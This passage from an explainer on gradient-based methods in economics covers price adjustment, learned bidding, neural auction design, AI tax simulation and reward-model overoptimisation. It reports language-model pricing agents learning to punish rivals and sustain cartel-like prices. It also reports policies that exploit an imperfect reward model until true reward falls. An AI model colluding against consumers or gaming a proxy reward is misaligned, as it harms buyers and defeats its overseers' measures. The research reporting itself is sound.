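For example, suppose a market has one unit each of bread and butter, at prices p and q. One buyer has 6 to spend and wants the two in equal amounts, so this buyer takes 6/(p + q) of each. A second buyer spends 1 on bread, and a third spends 1 on butter. The function is

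φ(p, q) = p + q − 6 log(p + q) − log p − log q

The slope of φ with respect to p is 1 − 6/(p + q) − 1/p, which is the supply of bread minus the demand for it. If both prices start at 2 and the step size is 1, gradient descent moves them to 3, 3.33, 3.53 and so on towards 4, where φ is lowest and supply equals demand for both goods. Nobody in the market computes φ, because each seller needs to know only the demand for one good.

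The symmetry test for gradients applies here too. A higher butter price lowers the demand for bread at a rate of 6/(p + q)², and a higher bread price lowers the demand for butter at the same rate. Cheung and colleagues proved that, when demand is differentiable, a market has such a convex function exactly when its matrix of demand derivatives is symmetric and price rises never increase the combined demand for the goods that became more expensive.

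Many markets where buyers have fixed budgets of money meet this condition, including markets for goods that people use together. If buyers want goods in fixed proportions, the number of price updates needed grows at most in proportion to the accuracy required. If the goods are less strictly complementary, it grows at most with the logarithm of the accuracy. Getting 1,000 times closer to equilibrium instead of 10 times closer therefore multiplies the bound by 100 in the first case and by 3 in the second.

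A convex function does not guarantee that prices settle. Suppose two brands of flour are identical and a buyer with 2 to spend always picks the cheaper one. At prices of 1.05 and 0.95, all the demand goes to the cheaper brand. With a step size of 0.1, its price rises to 1.06 and the other's falls to 0.95, so the brands keep swapping places. *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2023) proves convergence for a broad class of fixed-budget markets. Its bound worsens as buyers switch more sharply between goods, and convergence fails in the extreme case of identical goods.

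### Prices that go in circles

When people pay for their purchases by selling what they own, a price change also changes their incomes, and the convex function may not exist. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, gave an example with three people who each own one unit of a different good and want two goods in equal amounts. The first owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2, the second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. At equal prices, each person sells half a unit of their own good and buys half a unit of the other good they want, so the market is in equilibrium.

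If the price of good 1 rises slightly from there, its owner becomes richer and buys more of good 2, so the excess demand for good 2 rises at a rate of ¼. But a rise in the price of good 2 lowers the excess demand for good 1 at the same rate. The price of each good has no effect on its own excess demand at this point, because the effects on its buyer and its seller cancel. The matrix of derivatives is therefore antisymmetric, as it was for the two learners circling in the game f = xy.

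To prove that the prices never reach equilibrium, Scarf showed that the sum of their squares and the product of the three prices both stay constant as the prices move. The sum of squares is constant because everyone spends exactly what they earn. If that sum is 3, the product is 1 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else. Prices whose product starts at 0.9 therefore keep that product and circle the equilibrium forever.

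When prices are updated in finite steps, they spiral outwards. Near the equilibrium, with a step size of 0.1, each lap takes about 145 updates and ends 15% further from the equilibrium. Scarf found similar instability in examples with smoother preferences and less lopsided ownership, and thought it relatively common. According to *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), average prices in a laboratory market with human traders orbited when Scarf's model predicted orbits and converged when it predicted convergence, although the traders did not follow Walras's rule.

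In *Tractable General Equilibrium*, Goktas, Chura and colleagues (2025) adapted the rule along the lines of the extragradient method. The new rule takes a trial step, then updates the original prices using the excess demand at the trial prices. In Scarf's economy, the distance from the equilibrium then shrinks by about 13% per lap when prices are near it, instead of growing by 15%. Each seller still needs only the demand for one good. The method also converged in simulated economies with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods, after a search for a suitable step size.

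Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis argued in 2010 that no decentralised price-adjustment process reaches equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps in every economy. Goktas and colleagues avoid this obstacle by making an assumption about how smoothly demand changes along the path the prices take, but that assumption is hard to check before running the process.

### Learning to bid

Walras's buyers take prices as given, but in an auction with few bidders, each bid affects who wins and what they pay. An equilibrium is therefore a set of bidding strategies. In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. Suppose each of two bidders knows only their own value for the item, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

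If the rival bids half of their value, a bid of b wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b. For bids up to ½, that has probability 2b. A bidder with value v then expects a profit of

(v − b) × 2b

which is highest at b = v/2. Bidding half is therefore the best reply to a rival who bids half, so this is the equilibrium. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 bids 0.4, wins 80% of the time and expects a profit of 0.32.

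The slope of the expected profit is 2(v − b) − 2b. The first term is the gain from winning more often, and the second is the loss from paying more when the bid wins. But a learner that differentiates the profit from each simulated auction misses the first term. If it lost, a slightly different bid would also have lost, so the slope is 0. If it won, a slightly lower bid would have saved money, so the slope is −1. The average is −2b, which is negative for every positive bid.

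Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, point out that training by backpropagation steadily lowers bids until everyone bids zero. Suh and colleagues found the same fault with backpropagation in simulated physics when outcomes change abruptly.

They instead perturbed the strategy, using evolution strategies. Suppose a bidder bids a fraction s = 0.3 of their value. Against the equilibrium rival, the average profit over all values is 2s(1 − s)/3, for s up to ½. A copy with s = 0.2 earns 0.107 and a copy with s = 0.4 earns 0.160, so the estimated slope is 0.27 and s rises. The naive slope at the same point is −0.2. Comparing the averages works because the higher-bidding copy's average includes profit from the extra auctions it wins. Heidekrüger and colleagues gave each bidder a neural network that turns values into bids, and had the bidders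 learn against one another.

Randomising the bids also works, because it allows the use of the score-function estimator. A bidder with value 0.8 might draw bids from a bell curve centred near 0.3. Bids of 0.35 earn 0.315 on average and bids of 0.25 earn 0.275, so the estimator moves the centre of the curve up. However, the estimator becomes noisier as the curve narrows, and the curve must narrow to approach an equilibrium with bids that are not random.

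*Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler, 2023) smooths the auction itself. Each bidder receives a share of the item in proportion to e^(b/λ), where b is the bid, and pays for that share. With λ = 0.01, a bidder who bids 0.01 less than a single rival still gets 27% of the item, and a higher bid would increase the share. Backpropagation then gives useful slopes. An equilibrium of the smoothed auction is an approximate equilibrium of the real one, with an error that shrinks at least in proportion to λ. If λ is too small, the slopes near a tie become so steep that the estimates are noisy.

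The table gives results after 2,000 updates for first-price auctions in which values run from 0 to 1. The distance is the typical gap between the learned bids and the exact equilibrium.

| Method | Distance, 1 item | Distance, 8 separate items | Seconds per update, 1 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed strategies | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Randomised bids | 0.021 | 0.187 | 0.009 |
| Smoothed auction | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.009 |

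### Why bidders settle, and how to check

Learners that follow their own gradients can circle forever, so convergence in auctions needs an explanation. The explanation is simple when both bidders bid the same fraction s of their values v. A bid of b then wins with probability b/s, and the slope of the expected profit at b = sv is v(1 − 2s)/s. The slope is positive when s is below ½ and negative when s is above ½, so s moves towards ½.

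Convergence is much harder to prove for bid functions that are not straight lines, because the usual conditions for it fail in first-price auctions. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (2023) reports a numerical study of bid functions made of two straight pieces. Some paths moved away from the equilibrium for a while, but every path ended there.

In November 2026, Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* that payoff-gradient learning converges in a class of games that includes first-price auctions. The bidders may start from any continuous bid function that never falls as the value rises and never exceeds the value. The largest gap between a bid and its equilibrium level then shrinks continually, exponentially with two bidders and uniformly distributed values, and more slowly with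 more bidders.

The proof covers symmetric self-play, in which all bidders share one strategy and one update. Whether bidders who learn separately also converge is an open question, but *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) offers partial evidence. The general theory of no-regret learners allows outcomes far from equilibrium in some of these auctions. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues defined a smaller set of outcomes that gradient learners can produce, and found that in many auctions this set shrinks towards the equilibrium as the gaps between permitted bids get smaller.

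Where theory gives no guarantee, researchers can test whether learned strategies are close to an equilibrium. For each bidder, they hold the other bidders' strategies fixed, try a grid of alternative bids for each value in many simulated auctions, and record the most the bidder could gain by switching. If the largest gain for any bidder is ε, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium, apart from errors due to the grid and the sampling.

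Bids can be noticeably different from the exact equilibrium even when a bidder would gain little by switching. If both bidders bid 40% of their values, neither can gain more than 0.017 by changing a bid, although every bid is a fifth below its equilibrium level. The check is also harder for complex auctions. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) gives guarantees for estimates based on samples, but its error bounds for general auctions of bundles grow exponentially with the complexity of the auction.

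### Economies that unfold over time

Economists also need to find equilibria in models where people save, invest and plan for the future. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) begins with the Brock–Mirman growth model, which has an exact solution to test against. Each year an economy with capital K produces output Y = zKᵅ, where z is random productivity. It consumes part of the output, C, and saves the rest as next year's capital. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of log C over all future years, with each year counting β times as much as the one before.

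One way to solve the model is to let a neural network choose the saving rate, simulate many years, and follow the gradient of total utility back through the simulation. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.9. If the economy always saves a share s of its output, its lifetime utility is, apart from terms that don't depend on s,

10 log(1 − s) + 3.70 log s

Gradient ascent on this gives s = 0.27, which is the exact answer, αβ. The simulation must be long, because at β = 0.9 the weight on a year's utility takes 44 years to fall below 1%.

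The alternative is to minimise the error in an equation that must hold at the optimum. Saving one more unit this year costs 1/C in utility, and should bring an equal expected gain next year:

1/C = β × average of (α z′K′ᵅ⁻¹/C′)

where the dashes mark next year's values. Economists call this the Euler equation. Dividing the right-hand side by the left and subtracting the result from 1 gives an error, and with a constant saving share it simplifies to 1 − αβ/s. At s = 0.2 the error is −0.35, and a descent step on its square raises s towards 0.27. The loss has no data and no labels. It compares the network with the model's own equations, and each comparison needs only two consecutive years.

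Minimising equation errors also works for models with many different households. A market of self-interested households generally has no single lifetime utility to maximise, but each household has its own Euler equation, and training can minimise all the errors together. A final layer can rescale the network's outputs so that supply meets demand by construction.

The equation requires the error to be zero only on average. Suppose the error under the correct policy is +0.1 in good years and −0.1 in bad ones. It averages zero, but its average square is 0.01, so descent on squared errors from single years could move the network away from the correct policy. The same problem spoiled full gradient descent in the coin-toss game. Scheidegger's remedy is to average the error over several possible values of next year's productivity before squaring it. Five values are enough in the Brock–Mirman model.

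Scheidegger cites a much larger benchmark from 2022, an economy with 56 overlapping generations whose state takes 113 numbers to describe. A grid with ten points for each number would need 10¹¹³ points. The network instead trains on states that come up when the economy runs under the network's current policy. Its average error was of the order of 10⁻⁴, meaning consumption differed by about 0.01% from the level the Euler equation implies. As with auctions, this error measures how nearly the equilibrium conditions hold, not the distance from the exact solution.

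### Do agents trained on profit collude?

When the same firms compete repeatedly, high prices can also be an equilibrium if each firm would punish a rival for undercutting. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (October 2026), Tran and Yu tested whether agents trained on profit learn to punish undercutting. They argue that high prices alone are not evidence of collusion, because agents may charge too much out of habit or error. Collusion requires that the rival's response make undercutting unprofitable.

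They therefore copied a running market of two firms, forced one firm to cut its price for one period in the copy, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the original. Both versions used the same random numbers, so nearly all of the difference came from the cut. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1. A firm that only maximises its current profit has a response of 0.29 to 0.44, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

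Some agents were Q-learners, which store an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The others were small language models trained with GRPO. The price index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Each language model row shows one 0.6-billion-parameter model paired with a copy of itself.

| Agent | Price index | Rival's response to a cut | Does cutting pay? |
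|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Language model, untrained | 13.12 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | Not clearly |
| Trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against a rival that undercuts | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |

The Q-learners colluded, but the language model trained against itself learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one. Its copies never cheated systematically, so training gave it no reason to react to the other firm's price.

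The last two models in the table charged almost the same price and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But the model trained against a copying rival had learned only that its own price cuts later reduce its profit. When one copy of it cut its price by 10%, the other didn't respond, and the cut was profitable. The model trained against an undercutting rival had learned to match cuts, so its copies punished one another for cutting. This depended on crediting each price with later profits. With a discount factor of zero, the model trained against the undercutting rival ended near the competitive price.

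The punishment was weak. In the run shown, price cuts of 5% were still profitable, though cuts of 20% lost money. Only four of nine runs produced a high price that could not be profitably undercut by 10%, and in two others the copies undercut each other into a price war.

Against the undercutting rival, a deliberate price war would have earned more than matching, because it stopped the cheating for ten periods. No language model learned this unaided, because in each run the model tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to a cheat, too rarely for GRPO to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu replaced one reply in ten with a war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself, all four runs learned to wage wars, though mostly in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced one. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to wage wars in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30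 times as much experience.

The Q-learners behaved differently in a second market, where agents traded an asset on private information. They traded almost as cautiously as a cartel would, but when one agent was forced to deviate, it profited and its rival did not react. The cartel-like outcome came from a learning error, because the agents had abandoned aggressive orders that random noise made look bad.

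Tran and Yu trained language models with at most 4 billion parameters, and each model faced a single rival. GPT-5.2, one of the larger models with no market training, matched price cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

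## Can gradient methods design the rules of an auction or a tax?

The bidders and firms in the previous section learned to act under fixed rules. Sellers and governments choose the rules, and they can treat that choice as an optimisation problem too. A seller wants to maximise expected revenue, but doesn't know how much the bidders value the goods and has to rely on bids that may be false.

In the previous section's first-price auction, two bidders have values for one item that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A network trained only to raise payments would learn to charge the winner their full bid, which earns 0.667 on average if the bids are honest. But these bidders would again learn to bid half their value, and the average revenue would fall to 0.333. Designers therefore look for the best strategy-proof auction, in which no bidder can gain by misreporting a value. *GemNet*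 (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) explains that this restriction does not reduce revenue, because if an auction gives every bidder a best strategy whatever the others do, the designer can turn it into a strategy-proof auction with the same revenue.

Roger Myerson solved the case of a single item in 1981. Suppose there are two bidders, whose values for the item are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A bidder who faces a price of p buys with probability 1 − p, so the average revenue is p(1 − p). That equals the area under the line 2v − 1 between v = p and v = 1. Myerson called 2v − 1 the virtual value of a bidder with value v, and the formula differs for other distributions. The average revenue of a strategy-proof auction is the average virtual value of its winner, so the seller should sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keep the item if that value is negative.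 In this example, the higher bidder wins with a bid of at least ½ and pays the larger of ½ and the other bid. Bidders do best by bidding their true values, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price. The average revenue is 0.417.

Nobody has a general formula for the best auction of two or more items, because bundles complicate the problem. With one bidder and two items, selling each item at ½ earns 0.5 on average. In 2006 Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent proved that the best auction offers either item for 0.667 or both for 0.862, which earns 0.549. Dütting, Feng and colleagues point out in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2020) that even the case of two bidders and two items was still unsolved after decades of research. The main exception is a 2017 result by Andrew Yao for two items that can each have only two possible values.

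### Searching for the best lie

Dütting and colleagues designed RegretNet, which represents an auction as two neural networks. The allocation network takes in all the bids and outputs, for each item, the probability that each bidder gets it and the probability that nobody does. These probabilities add up to 1, so the auction cannot sell an item twice. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value of their expected share of the goods, calculated from their own bids. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than that share is worth to them.

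Bidders can still gain by lying under this design. RegretNet measures this with a bidder's regret, the most the bidder could gain by changing their bids while the others' bids stay the same. Suppose a bidder who values an item at 0.8 wins it and pays 0.8 when the only other bid is 0.5. A bid just above 0.5 would have won and saved nearly 0.3, so the regret is 0.3.

Each training update begins with 128 random sets of values. For every bidder in every set, the algorithm picks a false bid and improves it with 25 steps of gradient ascent on that bidder's profit. Slopes are useful here because the allocation probabilities change smoothly with the bids, unlike the outcome of a real first-price auction. The algorithm then holds the false bids fixed and changes the networks' parameters by a descent step on

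L = −revenue + Σ λᵢrᵢ + (ρ/2) Σ rᵢ²

where rᵢ is the average regret of bidder i. The last term is a penalty, and each λᵢ is a multiplier, a price on regret that the algorithm adjusts during training.

A simple case shows why the loss has both a multiplier and a penalty. Suppose each unit of regret r that the auction allows adds one unit of revenue. With the penalty alone, the loss is −r + (ρ/2)r², which is lowest at r = 1/ρ. At ρ = 10 the regret is 0.1, and a larger ρ reduces it but never removes it. RegretNet also raises each multiplier at intervals, by λ ← λ + ρr. Here the first update raises λ from 0 to 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the loss becomes 5r², which is lowest at zero regret. In a real network, the multiplier that would remove regret isn't known in advance and the search for profitable lies is incomplete, so a little regret remains when training stops.

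For one bidder and two items, RegretNet earned 0.554, slightly more than the 0.549 of the best possible strategy-proof auction, with an average regret below 0.001. Its allocations closely matched the optimal ones, but the boundaries between the regions where the bidder gets one item, both or neither were blurred. The older approach, a linear programme that lists every combination of values, scales badly. With two bidders, three items and only five possible values for each item, it took 69 hours, while RegretNet took about nine hours on the same auction with continuous values.

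### Making honesty exact with menus

Dütting and colleagues also built RochetNet, which handles only one bidder but is exactly strategy-proof. It learns a menu of up to 1,000 options, each with a price and a probability of getting each item, and gives the bidder the option that is best according to their bid. A false bid can't get the bidder a better option, because the menu stays the same. During training, a smooth average over the options replaces the choice so that the prices have a gradient. RochetNet matched the optimal revenue in about 10 minutes, compared with 11 hours for RegretNet. For a family of triangular value distributions, Dütting and colleagues inferred a formula from RochetNet's menus and then proved it optimal.

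Menus also work with several bidders, provided that no bidder's bid affects their own menu. Myerson's auction has this form. With two bidders, each can buy the item at ½ or at the other's bid, whichever is larger. If their values are 0.8 and 0.6, the first buys at 0.6 and the second declines a price of 0.8. With learned menus, two bidders may choose the same item. If each then got half, a bidder's share would depend on the other's choice, and bidders could gain by lying.

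Wang and colleagues' GemNet deals with this in two stages. In training, each bidder's menu depends only on the others' bids, and the loss is negative revenue plus a penalty when the bidders' combined choices exceed the supply. This makes conflicts rare, and a repair stage then removes the rest by changing prices. For each point on a grid of the others' values, an optimisation programme finds the smallest price changes that make every bidder prefer an option that doesn't conflict with the others' choices. Such changes always exist, since high enough prices make a bidder choose nothing.

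The repair must also cover values between the grid points. Wang and colleagues limit how fast the menus can change with the bids, and require the preferred option to beat every other by a margin larger than any change that could occur between a grid point and the values around it. They prove that the finished auction is exactly strategy-proof. For two bidders and two items, solving every programme directly would have taken about three years of computing. Skipping the grid points without conflicts and simplifying the rest cut this to about an hour, but the number of programmes grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items.

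The table gives average revenue when values are uniform between 0 and 1 and a bidder's value for several items is the sum of their separate values. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction gives the items to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because the winner took part. AMenuNet learns a generalised version of VCG. This version is strategy-proof whatever its parameters, but it cannot represent every strategy-proof auction.

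| Auction | Strategy-proof? | 2 bidders, 2 items | 2 bidders, 5 items | 3 bidders, 3 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Yes | 0.667 | 1.667 | 1.499 |
| Myerson's auction for each item | Yes | 0.833 | 2.083 | 1.592 |
| AMenuNet | Yes | 0.863 | 2.277 | 1.632 |
| GemNet | Yes | 0.878 | 2.310 | 1.675 |
| RegretNet | Nearly | 0.908 | 2.437 | 1.681 |

### An upper limit on revenue

This comparison cannot show whether RegretNet found better auctions or gained from its small violations of strategy-proofness. Settling that requires knowing the most that any strategy-proof auction could earn. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) gives a way to compute upper limits on that amount by gradient descent.

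As a small example of the method, suppose one bidder values an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A price of 1 always sells and a price of 2 sells half the time, so both earn 1 on average. The proof that no auction earns more starts with the average revenue and adds x times the amount by which a bidder with value 2 does better by being honest than by claiming a value of 1. In a strategy-proof auction this amount is never negative, so the total is at least the revenue. The proof then adds similar terms for the bidder's willingness to take part, with multipliers that make all the payments cancel. The rest depends only on whether the bidder gets the item, and its largest possible value is 1.5 − x, which is an upper limit on revenue for any x from 0 to ½. Gradient descent on this limit raises x to ½, where the limit is 1, so no auction can earn more than the two prices do.

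With several bidders and items there are far too many multipliers to list, so a neural network generates them. The payments cancel only if the multipliers balance, like flows through pipes. Jiang and colleagues had the neural network choose how each flow divides, then solved a system of linear equations for the flows that balance exactly. The resulting limit is therefore always valid, though it is loose if the network is badly trained.

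| Uniform values | GemNet | RegretNet | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 1.079 | 1.111 | 1.120 |

GemNet's revenue is within 1.8% of the limit in the first case and 3.7% in the second. Part of each gap is probably error in the limit, which Jiang and colleagues computed on a grid. For one bidder and two items, a grid with the same spacing gave 0.558, above the true optimum of 0.549. When values are not uniformly distributed, the limits they report apply to a version of the problem with a finite set of values.

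No strategy-proof auction can earn the revenue of 0.908 that RegretNet reported for two bidders and two items. With three bidders, RegretNet's revenue is below the calculated upper limit for strategy-proof auctions, so the calculation doesn't show whether one could match it.

### What a penalty leaves behind

RegretNet exceeded the limit by 0.016, although its measured regret was only about 0.001. A small regret can allow a much larger gain in revenue because a bidder loses little by bidding slightly away from the best bid. For example, in the first-price auction of the previous section, a bidder with a value of 0.8 who bids 0.44 instead of 0.4 gives up only 0.0032 in expected profit but raises the seller's average revenue by 0.034. Training that weighs revenue against regret will exploit this, and the reported revenue then includes the gain.

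That reported revenue also assumes honest bids, so the seller may earn less if bidders find the profitable lies. A low average regret can hide some large opportunities to gain by lying, since an average of 0.001 is compatible with a regret of 0.01 in up to a tenth of cases. Measured regret is also only a lower limit on the true regret, because numerical search may miss the most profitable lie (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*).

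Constraints are safest when the design makes them impossible to break, as with RegretNet's rule against selling an item twice. A penalty only discourages violations, so the result needs a separate check or repair, as in GemNet. Violations matter more in an auction than in most machine learning, because bidders have a reason to look for them. Few bidders would bother to lie for a gain of 0.001 in a one-off sale, but automated bidders in advertising auctions that run all day might.

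Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, trained a very small network to imitate Myerson's approach in single-item auctions where the bidders' values are related. In these auctions, raising a winning bid can change the seller's estimates of the other bidders' values so much that the winner loses, which breaks strategy-proofness. They therefore used an exact solver to check that a winner who bids more always still wins. If the check failed, they trained the network again, sometimes on the failures it had found, or raised the winner's price until the property held. Across the distributions in their main comparison, revenue averaged 0.26% below an upper limit that strategy-proof auctions may be unable to reach, compared with 2.7% below for a version of RegretNet that they had made exactly strategy-proof with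 the same tools. The exact check is practical only for tiny networks.

Kong and colleagues instead try to understand an already trained auction network. They break the network's internal values into 512 features, at most 32 of which are active at once. They then scale one feature up or down to see whether revenue, welfare or another economic quantity changes as predicted.

### Revenue, welfare and fairness together

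Governments that sell landing slots or radio frequencies care about both revenue and welfare, the total value of the goods to the people who receive them, and the two often conflict. In the auction for one item, Myerson's minimum price of ½ raises revenue from 0.333 to 0.417, but the item goes unsold a quarter of the time, which lowers average welfare from 0.667 to 0.583. Maximising revenue plus α times welfare gives a minimum price of 1/(2 + α). At α = 1 the minimum is ⅓, the revenue 0.395 and the welfare 0.642. Changing α gives the best available combinations of revenue and welfare, and the choice of α is political.

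Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, extend this to auctions of bundles and add fairness. At an airport, for example, a takeoff slot may be worthless without a landing slot, so bidders bid on packages. The networks' design prevents them from allocating more of a slot than exists, and a penalty on regret discourages bidders from lying. They measure fairness by the Jain index, which divides the square of the bidders' total gain by the number of bidders times the sum of their squared gains. If two bidders gain 3 and 1, the index is 16/(2 × 10) = 0.8, and it is 1 when gains are equal.

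In a case study of airport slots, one learned auction earned 180% more than VCG. VCG is a weak revenue baseline, since in the table above even a separate Myerson auction for each item beats it by up to 25%. The networks can also allocate fractions of packages, so a further, approximate step has to convert their output into real schedules. Pham and colleagues tested incentives before that step and don't claim that the final auction has low regret.

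Curry, Fan and colleagues (2025) knew of no general learned auctions in commercial use when they surveyed the field in *Automated Mechanism Design*. But they cite much simpler optimisation at Yahoo, where tuning a single parameter of the advertising auctions raised revenue by millions of dollars.

### Workers and a tax-setter

Tax design resembles auction design because a government wants to tax people according to how much they could earn but can see only what they actually earn. High rates pay for more redistribution but discourage work. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula that calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to tax.

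In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained simulated workers and a tax-setter together. In their main simulation, four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Each house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Workers maximise a measure that rises with the coins they hold, with diminishing returns, and falls with their labour. Each simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the tax-setter, which can't observe the workers' skills, sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation then shares the revenue equally among the workers.

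The workers and the tax-setter both learn with PPO, which doesn't require differentiating through the economy. The workers see the current tax rates and have trained under many others, so the tax-setter learns from results that include their response to a change in rates.

Zheng and colleagues used two definitions of social welfare. One is a weighted sum of the workers' own objectives, with more weight on poorer workers. The other is equality times productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. Suppose four workers have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins. Equality is 0.4 and the total is 100, so the product is 40. If a tax changes the holdings to 15, 15, 15 and 45, the total falls to 90, but equality rises to 0.67 and the product to 60. Another reasonable objective might rank the first outcome higher.

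Training the tax policy and the workers at the same time is unstable, as with GANs. Early in training, unskilled workers who face high taxes can learn not to work at all. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and kept tax rates close to random until the workers had learned to cope with a wide range of rates. Even so, social welfare rose and fell repeatedly during training.

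Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on a simple economy of 100 workers who each make one decision, where Saez's formula is optimal. The learned taxes closely matched it. In the more complex simulation with four workers, the learned taxes raised the weighted objective by more than 8% over Saez's formula and the product of equality and productivity by more than 12%. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. To make these comparisons fair, they used the elasticity at which Saez's formula performed best.

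The formula did worse because it assumes that one worker's choices don't affect another's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led that builder to buy less wood and stone, so the price of materials fell and the poorer workers who sold them earned less. With four workers, the learned schedule taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and the brackets on either side lightly.

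Some workers learned to game the taxes by shifting income between years. If the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on the rest, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a simplified version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income. The learned taxes lost revenue to gaming but still raised the most overall, because the tax-setter had trained against workers who did this.

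Zheng and colleagues say that these results are not ready for use as real policy. The simulated economy has at most ten workers and two raw materials, and it isn't based on real data on how people respond to taxes. The workers cannot hide income, they all use copies of the same network, and there is no proof that they found their best responses. If real people found better ways to avoid the tax, welfare would be lower than the simulation predicts. Similarly, RegretNet's revenue estimate can be too high when its search misses a bidder's most profitable lie.

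The learned schedule also depends heavily on the simulated world. Zheng and colleagues found a median distance of 0.15 between schedules from training runs with the same map, workers and objective, and 0.57 between schedules from runs where these differed. In some versions, tax rates depended on which workers started near the wood. A government would therefore need to know that its simulation resembled the real economy in the details that affect the schedule.

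## What happens when an objective is optimised too hard?

RegretNet's reported revenue and the tax-setter's simulated welfare can both be higher than what the systems would achieve in real use. The two main causes of such gaps are overfitting and over-optimisation.

Overfitting is a gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, using the same measure. A spam filter with many parameters might learn the quirks of the 1,000 emails it trained on and sort 99% of them correctly, but only 90% of new ones. Training on more emails shrinks this gap because the quirks of individual emails cancel out. Testing the filter on emails kept out of training reveals the gap.

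Over-optimisation is a gap between the measure and what it stands for, and more data of the same kind does not close it. For example, the shop fitted a straight line to its revenue at the only two prices it had ever charged, 10 and 20. Ten thousand more days of sales at those prices would have left the line's prediction for a price of 40 just as wrong, and testing the line on new days at those prices would not have revealed the error. The shop needed data from the higher prices that the optimiser was moving towards.

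People call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Chatbot developers often collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choices. If one answer scores 1 point more than the other, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score higher, using the score as a proxy for what people want.

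*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimising a policy against an imperfect reward model. Paying people to rate every version of a policy would have cost too much, so the study used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. Gao and colleagues used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, and optimised a policy against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

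They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning with PPO changes the policy's parameters. Best-of-n sampling leaves the parameters alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. These formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

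reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it then bends downward. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall to zero at d = 5, but reaching that distance would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

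Noise in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise that varies just as much, both following bell curves. An answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy can be expected to score only 1 above average on the gold reward. Stronger selection still raises the gold reward, but only half as much as it raises the proxy score, so such noise cannot make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

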